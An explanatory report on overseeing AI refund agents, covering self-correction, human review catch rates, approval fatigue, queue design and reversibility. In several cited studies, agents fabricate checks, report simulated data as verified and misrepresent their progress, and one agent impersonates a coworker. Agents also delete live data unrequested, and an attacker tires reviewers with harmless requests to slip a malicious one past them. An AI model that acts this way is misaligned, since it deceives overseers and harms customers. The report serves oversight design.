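| 10 | 12.6% | 23.2% |
| 20 | 15.5% | 18.5% |
| Many more | 16.7% | 16.7% |

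The self-correcting loop improves records with many errors but makes mostly accurate records worse. Mostly accurate records have few errors to fix and many correct entries to spoil, so the agent correcting them has to be far more careful. If 2% of entries are wrong and the agent fixes 10% of those in one pass, the pass adds more errors than it removes whenever the agent spoils more than about 0.2% of the correct entries.

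For a shop, each spoiled record can mean that a customer loses money. Suppose the agent rechecks 9,700 refunds of $40 each, and 194 of them were wrong. At the rates above, it correctly reverses about 19 of the 194, but it also charges about 190 customers who deserved their refunds. Roughly nine in ten of its corrections are mistakes, even though it handles 98% of the sound refunds correctly. An employee who reviewed every reversal before the charge went through would have about 210 cases to read, and would probably notice the problem within the first dozen.

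Real agents won't have constant rates. They tend to fix the easiest errors first, so *d* will probably fall on later passes, and if *w* stays the same, the long-run share of errors will be higher. But an agent will spoil fewer records if it leaves them alone once it has confirmed them. The model also treats records as independent, whereas in a ledger one bad correction can make several others look necessary. Nobody appears to have published values of *d* and *w* for refund agents. A shop can estimate them by having employees check a sample of records before and after a pass.

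### When agents ignore the evidence

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents fix a record once they see evidence that it is wrong. They studied 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions, and traced each failure back to the first mistake that led to it.

The first mistake typically came about 18% of the way through the run. Most often the agent had enough information but chose wrongly, or it made something up, such as a fact or a check it had never performed. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on that evidence. In 41 runs an agent had the evidence but never mentioned it, and in 19 more an agent acknowledged it and continued anyway. One agent noted that its distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported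 the gyms as verified.

Noticing a problem did not help much either. An agent or a software check flagged one in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response in any run completely removed the error. Typically, the agent made a new plan based on the same false belief. For example, a refund agent might wrongly believe that a customer never returned a lamp. When the bank declines a charge to the customer's card, the agent tries a second card, and when that fails it reduces the customer's store credit, all without rereading the warehouse record. For the same reason, restoring an agent to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 of the runs.

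Wang and colleagues give a stranger example from another set of runs. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where some files were. Instead, it renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

These findings are limited because a Claude model did all the annotation, and the researchers did not check its agreement with people on the full set of labels. They compared where it placed the first mistake with existing human labels in 88 runs, and the two were within one step in 59% of them. Perfect agreement was unlikely because the two sets of labels mark slightly different things.

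More importantly, the sample included only failed runs. If agents usually notice contrary evidence and correct themselves, those runs succeed and are left out, so the 88% can't be read as the chance that an agent will ignore evidence. Almost none of the runs changed anything outside the test, so they show how agents hold on to a false belief but not what happens once money has moved.

### When self-correction works

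Self-correction is most likely to work when the agent checks its output against something it did not produce. If the shop's ledger shows one $40 refund and the bank statement shows two, the agent has a specific discrepancy to investigate and a good reason to think the ledger is incomplete. Neither the agent nor a second model would get new evidence from rereading the ledger alone.

Suppose the agent in the loop model may change a record only when the bank statement contradicts it, and that this outside check raises *d* to 80% and lowers *w* to 0.1%. One pass over the 9,700 refunds would then fix about 155 of the 194 errors and spoil about ten sound records. The long-run share of errors would be about 0.12% instead of 17%. These numbers are also invented, but a drop in errors is plausible because the agent now leaves most sound records unchanged.

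The failed runs give some support to this. Wang and colleagues' annotator judged that an independent reviewer who read the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of them, and that checking the agent's beliefs against the outside world could have caught it in 43%. These percentages are informed guesses, because nobody reran the tasks with the checks in place.

A check has to be independent, which can be hard to tell from the paperwork. In one APEX-Accounting task, Muse Spark 1.1 had to verify how a law firm recorded costs it had paid on behalf of clients. The firm's cost ledger and the matching account in its general books both showed a balance of zero, and the model concluded that the dollar amounts needed no correction. The balances agreed because both left out $23,500 in contract attorney fees that belonged in that account, which someone had recorded as an ordinary expense.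 The model had never opened the document that governed how the firm could recover its costs.

The shop's refund agent runs the same risk if it relies on its own note that a lamp came back. The shop's software should record who made each entry and block the agent from citing its own entries as evidence for a correction. It should also prevent the agent from editing the bank statement or the warehouse scans. Changing the same record a second time should require new evidence, since otherwise the agent may switch the record back and forth.

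An outside record also has to be relevant to the fact in dispute. A bank statement can show that the shop paid a refund twice, or paid $400 instead of $40, but not whether the lamp was cracked when it arrived. It also wouldn't have helped with the $15,000, where the money was real but a letter from the donor was missing. If no outside record can answer the question, a cautious agent would leave the first decision alone and escalate the case, because a second guess from the same evidence could take $40 from a customer who was right.

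## Whether human reviewers catch wrong decisions

Escalating a case helps only if the person who receives it notices what is wrong. In recent experiments, reviewers caught from about 5% to 75% of planted errors. Their confidence was a poor predictor of how many they caught. Detection depended more on what evidence they could see and whether they knew what to look for.

No published experiment appears to have measured how well professionals check an AI agent's decisions on refunds, insurance claims or benefits. The closest evidence comes from studies of programmers, volunteers, bank staff and three fraud analysts.

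### One dangerous command among routine ones

In August 2026, Anthropic published a large experiment to support making auto mode, its form of machine review, the default in Claude Code. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. As Claude Code worked, it asked them to approve its commands. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text was different. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals.

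They refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught few of the commands that auto mode missed. If either the testers or auto mode could have stopped a command, 943 would have been stopped, six more than with auto mode alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. The commands it missed may have been harder for people to recognize too, but six cases are too few to be sure.

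Anthropic has a commercial interest here, because fewer interruptions make its product more attractive. The testers also had none of their own files at risk, and some may have reasonably assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much damage. They were trying to finish coding work, whereas a refund clerk's main job is to review. But a wrong $40 refund is harder to spot than the clearly dangerous command in the test, because it usually looks just like a correct one. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how a refund clerk would do, though it is good evidence that people can approve a request without really reading it.

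Anthropic's data from ordinary use suggest the same thing. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. That rate alone doesn't show that they miss bad commands, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% if only one command in a hundred were bad. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them for approval. They can usually tell whether a plan is what they wanted, while a command may mean little to them. Some of the rejections are probably changes of mind rather than caught mistakes. Many users avoid approvals altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them.

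Anthropic also looked for actual harm in May and June 2026 sessions that its safety system had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

This comparison is weaker than the experiment. It covers only flagged sessions, so if the safety system flags auto mode sessions for milder reasons, auto mode will look safer than it is. Users also choose their mode, so users in the two modes may have been doing different work.

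### Approval fatigue

The testers refused fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, from about 17% of those that appeared early to about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline is consistent with approval fatigue, though differences between people could explain part of it, since testers who click through quickly reach the fiftieth request sooner.

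Something similar seems to happen over months of real work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the first and last tenths of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

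Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so they couldn't rule out that reviewers were right to approve more of the agents' code because the agents had improved. The rise in approvals tracked how many reviews a person had done and had little to do with the date, which counts against that explanation. The same projects' approval rate for code written by people fell over the period, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything, but this would also happen if the agents were improving. A shop whose refund clerks began approving more refunds would face the same question, and could settle it by having someone else recheck a sample of the approved refunds.

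Some people respond to too many approval requests by turning them off. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analyzed 290 public reports about coding agents that misused files or had flaws that would let them do so. How users reviewed the agent's actions contributed to 105 of these reports. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval request did not make clear what the command would do to the user's files. People mostly write such reports when something has gone wrong, so the numbers don't measure how often review fails. A clerk usually can't turn approval requests off, but approving them all unread has the same effect.

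*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models how escalating every case to human reviewers can be less safe than escalating a few, though asking reviewers less often doesn't guarantee better answers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 11 that the day's tasks required and seven that nobody had requested, such as adding $12 travel insurance or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

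One group reviewed every action and allowed 40% of the unrequested ones. A second group reviewed only ten actions, because a model had already allowed eight harmless ones, and the group allowed 46% of the unrequested actions. A third group set rules in advance, but most of the rules required the assistant to ask, so each person still saw about 11 requests. This group allowed 67% of the unrequested actions it was asked about. All three groups felt about equally in control.

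Eighteen requests are probably too few to tire anyone, so these results don't refute approval fatigue. The money also wasn't real, and some of the approvals were reasonable, such as when 30 of the 34 people in the first group let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. But about a third of that group accepted the insurance, and about a third accepted the lounge pass. A shop that cuts its clerks' workload still has to give them a way to tell when a plausible payment is wrong.

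### Busy reviewers who miss the error

People can do a lot of checking and still not check the right thing. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 36 people each used an AI agent to complete six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks did not detect. Participants had been warned in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functions.

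In one task, which was similar to the shop's problem, the code had to add up each member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again might not reveal the error, but entering a $40 charge and a $40 refund would, because the total should be zero.

Across all the tasks with a hidden error, there were 71 attempts with usable results:

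| How far people got | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the automatic checks | 65 |
| Produced evidence that would expose the error | 35 |
| Understood what that evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the error | 28, including two found in other ways |

Many of the others had rerun an old example or asked the agent to check its own work. In five attempts, people had the result that revealed the error on the screen but didn't realize what it meant. In 79% of the cases where people missed the error, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

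The overall catch rate of 39% depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund error, but only one of 12 fixed an error in a class schedule. A shop therefore can't assume that a clerk who is good at spotting duplicate refunds will also spot a misread policy. The catch rate also rose with skill, from 17% of the hidden errors for beginners to 57% for advanced programmers.

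*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. It reports three studies, each with 12 technology company employees. In the first, people ran several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none of them worked out the correct saving.

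The second study tested three ways of summarizing what the agent had done. People recognized 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a written summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Each display was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's steps had looked reasonable. A refund agent that lists "checked order, checked policy, checked delivery" could similarly reassure a clerk, even if it misread the delivery record.

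For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the agent's full record and linked each item to the evidence. Twelve new people judged four answers with this display and four with the original one. They took 230 seconds on average to find errors with the new display, compared with 271 with the original. They judged 37 of 48 answers correctly (77.1%) with the new display and 35 of 48 (72.9%) with the original.

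The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the small gain of two correct judgments came from accepting more of the right answers. When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7. The study was too small to rule out a modest improvement in catching errors. Still, a shop that chose a review screen because its clerks worked faster and felt surer with it could easily end up catching no more wrong refunds.

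### Professionals and automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation instead of weighing the evidence. Unlike approval fatigue, it can affect the first case of the day as much as the last.

Professional experience does not seem to prevent reviewers from following bad AI advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. The professionals followed the advice equally often whether the system was designed to be fair or discriminated, so their review did not filter out the discrimination. The fair system reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not eliminate it, according to the EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission.

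The experiment closest to refunds is older and involves a simpler kind of AI. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) used three professional fraud analysts and real past purchases from a large online retailer. The retailer's software gave each purchase a risk score, approved purchases with low scores, rejected those with high scores and sent the rest to a person. About 15% of the purchases sent to a person were fraudulent.

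| What the analysts saw | Fraud caught | Legitimate purchases wrongly declined | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details | 49% | 19% | 79 seconds |
| Details and risk score | 49% | 12% | 51 seconds |
| Details, score and an explanation of the score | 38–41% | 8–12% | 58–67 seconds |

With the score, the analysts worked faster and blocked fewer honest customers, but they caught no more fraud. The last row covers three methods of explaining the score. Explanations generally made the analysts slower and more confident. The analysts also caught less fraud with them, but the drop was small enough to be chance. The results of an earlier experiment in the same setting, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), had favored explanations, but half of the purchases in it were fraudulent, and its scoring treated a missed fraud and a blocked customer as equally bad.

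The study had only three analysts, and they went through the conditions in a fixed order, so practice could explain some of the differences. Their 49% still compares well with the testers' 13.6%, especially since these purchases were the hardest for the software to classify. But the analysts were looking for fraud and knew from experience that it was fairly common among such purchases, and a clerk who expects two wrong refunds in a hundred may not look as hard.

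Human review has also improved the decisions of software that was already accurate. Tian Lu, who ran a field experiment on loan decisions, describes the results in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). The reviewers corrected a small number of mistakes, mainly in cases where the factors behind the algorithm's recommendation seemed to contradict one another. Seeing those factors did not make reviewers disagree with the algorithm much more often, but they were right more often when they did. Together, the reviewers and the algorithm rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. Reviewers who overrode the algorithm too often made the decisions worse.

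The reason explanations helped with loans but not with fraud is unclear. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that their software relied on the same signals the analysts already used, so it gave the analysts no new information. The loan reviewers could use the explanation to find an inconsistency. A refund clerk may learn little from "high risk because the account is new" but can investigate a discrepancy such as "refund approved as damaged, but the customer wrote that it arrived late."

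The evidence is even more limited for public benefits. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites a randomized trial in which chatbots helped caseworkers answer factual questions when the chatbots were accurate. Answering factual questions is a different task from judging whether an agent was right to refuse someone benefits.

### Better evidence on the reviewer's screen

The clearest improvement in these studies came from showing reviewers records that the agent did not write. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to each approve or deny 12 requests from an AI agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies the full invoice rows into a file and asks to send it. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks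 ordinary, so the request seems fine unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

Each volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Bad requests refused | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 45% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 57% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 68% | 88% | 39 seconds |
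| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 76% | 86% | 33 seconds |

Most of the gain came from adding facts. The last step, which only rearranged them, may have helped, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. When people had to trace a dependency across several steps to spot the violation, they approved 7 of 30 bad requests on each of the last two screens.

A real shop would get far fewer bad requests, so a larger share of refusals would be mistaken. Suppose six of the 300 large refunds in a month are wrong. At the rates for the best screen, a reviewer would stop four or five of them but also refuse about 42 valid ones. Reviewers who know that errors are rare would probably refuse fewer of both. Even so, a refusal should lead to a closer look at the claim, because most of the customers refused may be owed the money.

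For the cracked lamp, a useful screen would show the courier's report and the warehouse scan, both taken directly from the source systems, beside the customer's photograph and the policy clause. It could show the agent's summary last, or hide it until the clerk has formed a view. It could also include a question with a checkable answer, such as whether the lamp in the photograph is the model in the order. Asking "Is this refund correct?" would encourage the general checking that missed so many errors in the programming study.

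### Fewer and larger decisions

Zhong and colleagues built a system that holds all of an agent's file changes until the user can review them together, and shows the agent what each of its commands changed. In eight of 11 tests with hidden damage, the agents noticed the damage and undid it. In the other three, the system held the changes so that the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, the system interrupted users less and agents succeeded as often as before. The tests did not measure how carefully real users would read the final list of changes.

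A shop could hold the day's refunds for a clerk to review in batches, or it could ask a supervisor to decide the rule behind a batch. For example, deciding whether to accept claims without a warehouse scan might settle 200 refunds. The supervisor can spend half an hour on that decision, while a clerk could never spend that long on each $40 claim. But a hasty mistake would affect all 200 refunds, so the shop would need to check a few of them before releasing the rest. Claude Code users readily reject plans, which offers some support for this approach, although nobody has tested it on refunds.

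### Time and authority to refuse

In the programming study, people averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Repairing the code took some of the extra time, so spending longer didn't necessarily cause the success. But a clerk with a quota of 200 cases an hour has no time to open the courier's report, even if the review screen is well designed.

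The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), says it is an assumption that people who oversee automated systems have the authority to decide. At a shop, a clerk may need a manager's permission to reject the agent's proposal, or may have to explain every delayed refund but never an approved one. Both rules make approving the easier choice. A clerk with real authority can hold a case, ask the customer or the courier for more evidence, and overrule the agent without losing a bonus. None of the experiments here varied the reviewers' authority, so the argument for giving them more rests more on common sense than on data.

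The shop can test whether any of this works by adding a few invented claims that should fail to the day's cases, with the payment step disconnected, and telling the clerk afterwards which ones they missed. Dissanayake and colleagues showed people their results after three tasks, and the share of hidden errors they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, though practice may also have helped. People may not stay alert for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between, and that second group had just six people.

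Planted cases should therefore appear regularly and include refusals and reversals as well as payments. The shop will also need a good number of them. If a clerk catches eight of 20 planted cases, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%, and the threshold for review would differ more than threefold across that range.

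## How a review queue works and how much it can carry

A review queue is the list of escalated cases waiting for a person, along with rules for their order, how long they may wait and what happens if nobody reviews them in time. These rules matter most when cases arrive faster than people can review them, because a shop can then pay or refuse claims that nobody has read, even though its policy requires human approval.

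### From the agent's request to a person's answer

Suppose the agent is about to refund $600 for a damaged table. Before any money moves, the shop's software checks whether its rules require a person to review the request. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, recommends fixed rules for this step because text in a customer's email could cause a language model to mark the case as low-risk. The rules can depend on the type of action and on circumstances such as an unusual hour or a sudden run of claims.

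*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026) describes a detailed design in which each rule allows an action, denies it or sends it to a person. When rules of equal priority conflict, denial overrides human approval, which overrides permission. So if one rule allows refunds under $250 and another of equal priority requires approval for new accounts, a new customer's $90 refund joins the queue. If no rule matches, the software denies the action. In a benchmark of 1,400 business scenarios, the software decided correctly 94.1% of the time, which means it made about 80 wrong decisions before any human review.

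The software then saves the case file and notifies a reviewer. AWS suggests including the proposed action, the data behind it, the agent's reasoning and the likely consequences. The agent's reasoning should probably come last, as on other review screens.

Each rule also names who may decide. In a banking example from Raghav and colleagues, the agent can place a temporary hold on a suspicious transaction on its own, but only a fraud officer can approve rejecting the transaction permanently. The system then has to follow the officer's decision. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, warns that some reviews are only advisory, so the system can record a rejection and carry out the action anyway.

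The simplest way to order a review queue is first come, first served. The shop shouldn't sort by amount alone, because a small refund that looks wrong can put more money at risk than a large one that looks right. If a person will review every refund before it takes effect, the order only changes how long each customer waits. In that case, the shop should start with whoever would be harmed most by waiting, such as someone who needs the money for rent. It should start with the riskiest cases if some will time out before anyone reviews them, or if reviewers make more mistakes as the day goes on. Either way, the shop needs a maximum wait so that low-priority cases eventually reach the top.

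When the reviewer approves the refund, the software should check the facts again before paying. The customer may already have recovered the $600 through their bank during the three days the refund was in the queue.

### When nobody answers in time

A case may arrive when nobody is available to approve it, such as on a Friday night or while the only approver is on vacation. AWS calls an approval step with no time limit a common mistake, because the agent's work can stall indefinitely. If a time limit passes without a decision, the software can hold the action, cancel it or let it proceed.

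| What the agent wants to do | Hold | Cancel | Proceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a $600 refund | The customer waits | The customer gets nothing, though nobody read the claim | The shop may pay a false claim |
| Refuse a $600 claim | The customer waits | The claim stays open and still needs an answer | The agent alone has refused the customer |
| Take back a $40 refund | The customer keeps the $40 for now | The customer keeps the $40 | The customer may wrongly lose $40 |

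In the design by Raghav and colleagues, a company can set a timeout to cancel the action or keep it on hold, but not to let it proceed. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes three steps that handle time limits differently. The "escalate" step suspends the agent until a person or another authority responds, and its definition includes no time limit. The "pause" step can have one, but the agent resumes when the time runs out. A programmer who used "pause" to wait for a clerk could therefore let the $600 refund go out before anyone reviewed it. The "defer" step waits for a condition until a deadline and then has the software reconsider, which often leads to escalating the case.

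Different rows of the table need different defaults. Canceling works well for reversals, because the agent can propose the charge again if it finds better evidence. With large refunds, canceling would deny customers valid claims because the shop was short of staff. The shop could instead hold the payment, pass the case to a second reviewer after a day and alert a manager after two days, so that the hold doesn't become a refusal in practice because nobody followed it up.

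The shop should also keep proposed refusals on hold and tell the customer why. If it still hasn't reviewed a small claim after a week, it could pay the claim. The shop would then bear the cost of having too few reviewers, which gives it a reason to hire more. Some people would learn to send false claims in December, so this should apply only to small amounts.

### Hours of work

At four minutes a case, reviewing all 10,000 of the shop's monthly requests takes about 667 hours, or a little over four full-time jobs. Reviewing only the 300 large refunds takes 20 hours.

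The real queue would be longer than 300 cases. If the shop also reviews 500 proposed refusals, 100 reversals and a sample of 300 small refunds, it has 1,200 cases. At four minutes each, they take 80 hours, or half of a full-time job. Refusals may well take longer, because the clerk has to look for evidence the agent missed.

How the company writes its rules can greatly change this total. Tallam wants approval to depend on an action's effect, so that an agent cannot avoid review by splitting one large refund into several small credits. In the customer-service example, any action that gives a customer money triggers escalation. Taken literally, that rule would send every $5 credit to the queue and bring back most of the 667 hours. A limit on each customer's total over 90 days would catch the split refund with far less review work.

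Tallam's test software applied such rules in about 5 to 15 millionths of a second per decision, so nearly all of the delay comes from waiting for people. Tallam suggests keeping the share of actions that need approval within a target range, because too few reviews leave serious actions unchecked and too many exhaust the reviewers.

### Why waits grow sharply near capacity

A reviewer who takes four minutes a case can handle 15 an hour. If 14 arrive an hour, the reviewer has four minutes to spare on average, but some cases will still have to wait because they don't arrive evenly. If none come in for ten minutes, the reviewer can't save that time for later, and if six arrive at once, most of them have to wait.

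The simplest queue model assumes one reviewer, cases that arrive at random and review times that vary widely around the average. In the long run, the average time a case spends waiting and under review, in hours, is

1 ÷ (cases the reviewer can handle per hour − cases arriving per hour)

With 12 arrivals an hour, this gives 1 ÷ (15 − 12), or 20 minutes. With 14, it gives a full hour.

| Arrivals an hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time per case | Cases still open after an hour |
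|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 50% | 8 minutes | Under 0.1% |
| 10 | 67% | 12 minutes | 0.7% |
| 12 | 80% | 20 minutes | 5% |
| 14 | 93% | 60 minutes | 37% |
| 14.5 | 97% | 2 hours | 61% |

At 15 or more arrivals an hour, the queue keeps growing. Just below that rate, it recovers very slowly from a busy spell. At 14 arrivals an hour, the reviewer can reduce a backlog by only one case an hour, so clearing five cases takes about five hours.

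The last column shows why the timeout default matters. With a one-hour limit, a rise from 12 to 14 arrivals an hour could raise the share of cases that time out from 5% to more than a third. The true share would be somewhat lower, because cases that time out leave the queue and shorten the wait for the rest. Even so, if the default is to proceed, many payments would go out unreviewed on busy days.

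The model overestimates some waits. If every review took exactly four minutes, the averages would be 12 minutes at 12 arrivals an hour and 32 minutes at 14. But refund claims often come in bursts, for example after a holiday or a bad batch of lamps, which makes waits longer than the model predicts.

A small shop can have this problem too. The 300 large refunds come to about 14 per working day, so a shop that sets aside an hour a day to review them would use 95% of that time. By the same formula, the average refund would get a decision in about 1.4 working days. If the shop set aside an hour and a half, it would decide most refunds within the day.

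A small cut in review time can greatly reduce delays. If software collects the records in advance and cuts the average review from four minutes to three, a reviewer can handle 20 cases an hour instead of 15. At 14 arrivals an hour, the average time from a case's arrival to its decision then falls from 60 minutes to 10. Easier checking may also make reviewers more careful. Jarmak describes five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) in which people engaged more with the task when checking an AI's answer took less effort. The shop gains nothing, however, if reviewers save the minute by not opening the photograph.

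The other change is to have reviewers share a queue. If two reviewers had separate queues, each with 14 arrivals an hour, a case would take an average of 60 minutes from arrival to decision. If they shared one queue with 28 arrivals an hour, the average would fall to about 31 minutes, because neither would sit idle while the other had a backlog.

### When reviewers tire

The queue formula assumes that the 100th review of the day is as good as the first. *Oversight Has a Capacity* models what happens if later reviews are worse. It uses 125 actions by coding agents, such as deleting files or deploying software. Many were chosen because they were hard to judge. One person labeled 83 of the 125 as dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. A language model and some fixed rules scored each action for risk, and a simulated reviewer saw every action above a chosen score.

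In the simulation, the reviewer catches every dangerous action for the first 25 reviews. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each review, reaching 60% at the 45th review and 20% at the 65th, where it stays. Other runs use reviewers who begin to tire after 10 or 50 reviews.

| Reviews before fatigue begins | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are escalated |
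|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the shop escalates too little, the agent carries out dangerous actions that no one sees, but if it escalates too much, harmless cases use up the reviewer's attention before the dangerous ones arrive. The paper's calculation counts a missed severe danger as 50 times worse than a false alarm, so escalating nearly everything comes out best as long as the calculation ignores reviewer fatigue.

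This simulation had no human reviewers. The paper assumes that reviewers tire and how fast, so its results show only what would happen if they did tire that way. It also assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, which the experiments on human catch rates clearly contradict.

The high rates of harm also depend on an unusually large share of dangerous actions. Even if a perfect filter escalated only the 83 dangerous actions, a reviewer who tires after 25 would miss about 37% of them. Far fewer cases in a refund queue are bad, with perhaps two wrong payments in a hundred. A refund clerk who read 120 cases in a day, tired at the same rate and didn't recover over lunch would catch about 79% of the morning's errors and 20% of the afternoon's.

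The order of cases also matters. The simulated reviewer's load builds up as actions arrive, so a harmless case makes the reviewer more likely to miss a dangerous one that comes later. If the riskiest cases came first, adding safer ones at the end would never let more harm through in this model, because even an exhausted reviewer catches 20%. A coding agent often needs an answer before its next step, so its cases are hard to reorder. A shop can sort its refunds by risk each morning, which makes a long queue less of a problem if its risk scores are reasonably accurate.

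An attacker could also tire reviewers on purpose. The paper simulates a malicious action hidden among harmless ones. When the software escalated 88% of the harmless actions, sending 50 harmless actions got the malicious one past the reviewer 40% of the time. When it escalated only 26%, the attack failed until the attacker sent about 100 harmless actions. A fraud ring could try this by sending dozens of ordinary claims before a large false one, especially if it knows the shop reviews claims in order of arrival.

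The paper limits its argument to judgments that nobody can settle later. It excludes bank fraud, for example, because a bank eventually learns which transactions were fraudulent and can measure whether its software or its reviewers did better. Refunds fall in between, since outside records can confirm some mistakes but not others.

### Ways to carry more

A clerk who reads a batch of 40 similar refunds on one screen in 30 minutes saves more than two hours compared with reading them separately. A supervisor who spends half an hour on a rule that settles 200 claims saves nearly 13 hours. Zhong and colleagues tested a form of batching on file changes but did not measure how carefully people read each batch.

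AWS describes a related shortcut in which a reviewer approves a pattern once and matching actions then skip the queue. It recommends limiting each approval to a specific action or set of values and making it easy to revoke. A reviewer might reasonably approve all refunds under $50 for parcels the courier has reported lost, but approving every refund this way would end human review of refunds.

**Planted test cases** also take up capacity, and 100 a month add nearly seven hours. The programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues gives some support for using them. The shop can also use them to check whether its own clerks tire during the day, but it would need many. With 50 in the morning and 50 in the afternoon, a drop in the catch rate from 60% to 40% would only just be distinguishable from chance.

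**Rotation.** In the simulation, five fresh reviewers who each took 25 of the 125 actions would catch every dangerous one, but only because the paper assumes that fresh reviewers are perfect. The paper doesn't model recovery, so it doesn't show whether an hour of other work would restore a clerk's attention. A shop could test this by comparing the share of planted cases that clerks catch just before and just after a change of task.

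Having a second person check the shop's 30 largest refunds each month would add only two hours of work. Two reviewers who each catch 60% of errors would together catch 84% if their mistakes were unrelated. They will probably catch fewer, since both may trust the same misleading photograph. The second reviewer should decide before seeing the first one's answer, because otherwise they may just agree with it. AWS recommends considering several reviewers for high-risk actions but offers no test results.

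**Pausing the agent.** When the queue is full, the shop can stop the agent from adding to it. This works well for coding agents, which create much of the work that people review. Jarmak cites a report that agents at the payments company Stripe produce more than 1,300 code changes a week. But refund claims come from customers and keep arriving when the agent stops. Pausing it mostly means that customers wait for a reply while their claims sit outside the review queue. Some customers will also send their claims again, so the shop should merge duplicates before they reach a reviewer.

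A pause is more useful for work that a refund agent creates itself. An agent that rechecks 9,700 old refunds could propose about 210 reversals in one pass, which would take about 14 hours to review. Nobody is waiting for those reversals, so the software can pause the rechecking whenever the queue is long and leave the clerks free to help customers who are owed money.

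## Whether a wrong decision can be undone

A shop can tolerate some mistakes getting past its reviewers if it can undo them later. But people who call an agent's action "reversible" may mean that the agent can return to an earlier state, that the shop can stop the money before it arrives, or that somebody can make up for the loss afterwards. Of the three, only stopping the money leaves everyone roughly where they started.

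### What "reversible" can mean

Many agent systems save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's conversation, notes and progress. After a crash, an operator can restore the agent from a checkpoint instead of starting again. Restoring the agent doesn't reverse payments it has already made. It often doesn't fix the agent either, because Wang and colleagues found that a restored agent may follow the same faulty plan again.

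Cancelling a payment before it settles works better, because the customer never has the money. A hold gives the shop time to do this.

After settlement, the shop can only compensate, by making a second transaction to offset the first. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), a test of how agents recover from faults, labels a tool's effects as "reversible", "compensatable" or "irreversible". A shop could label its own tools this way. Many actions that look reversible, including most refunds, would be compensatable at best.

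### A refund that the customer has spent
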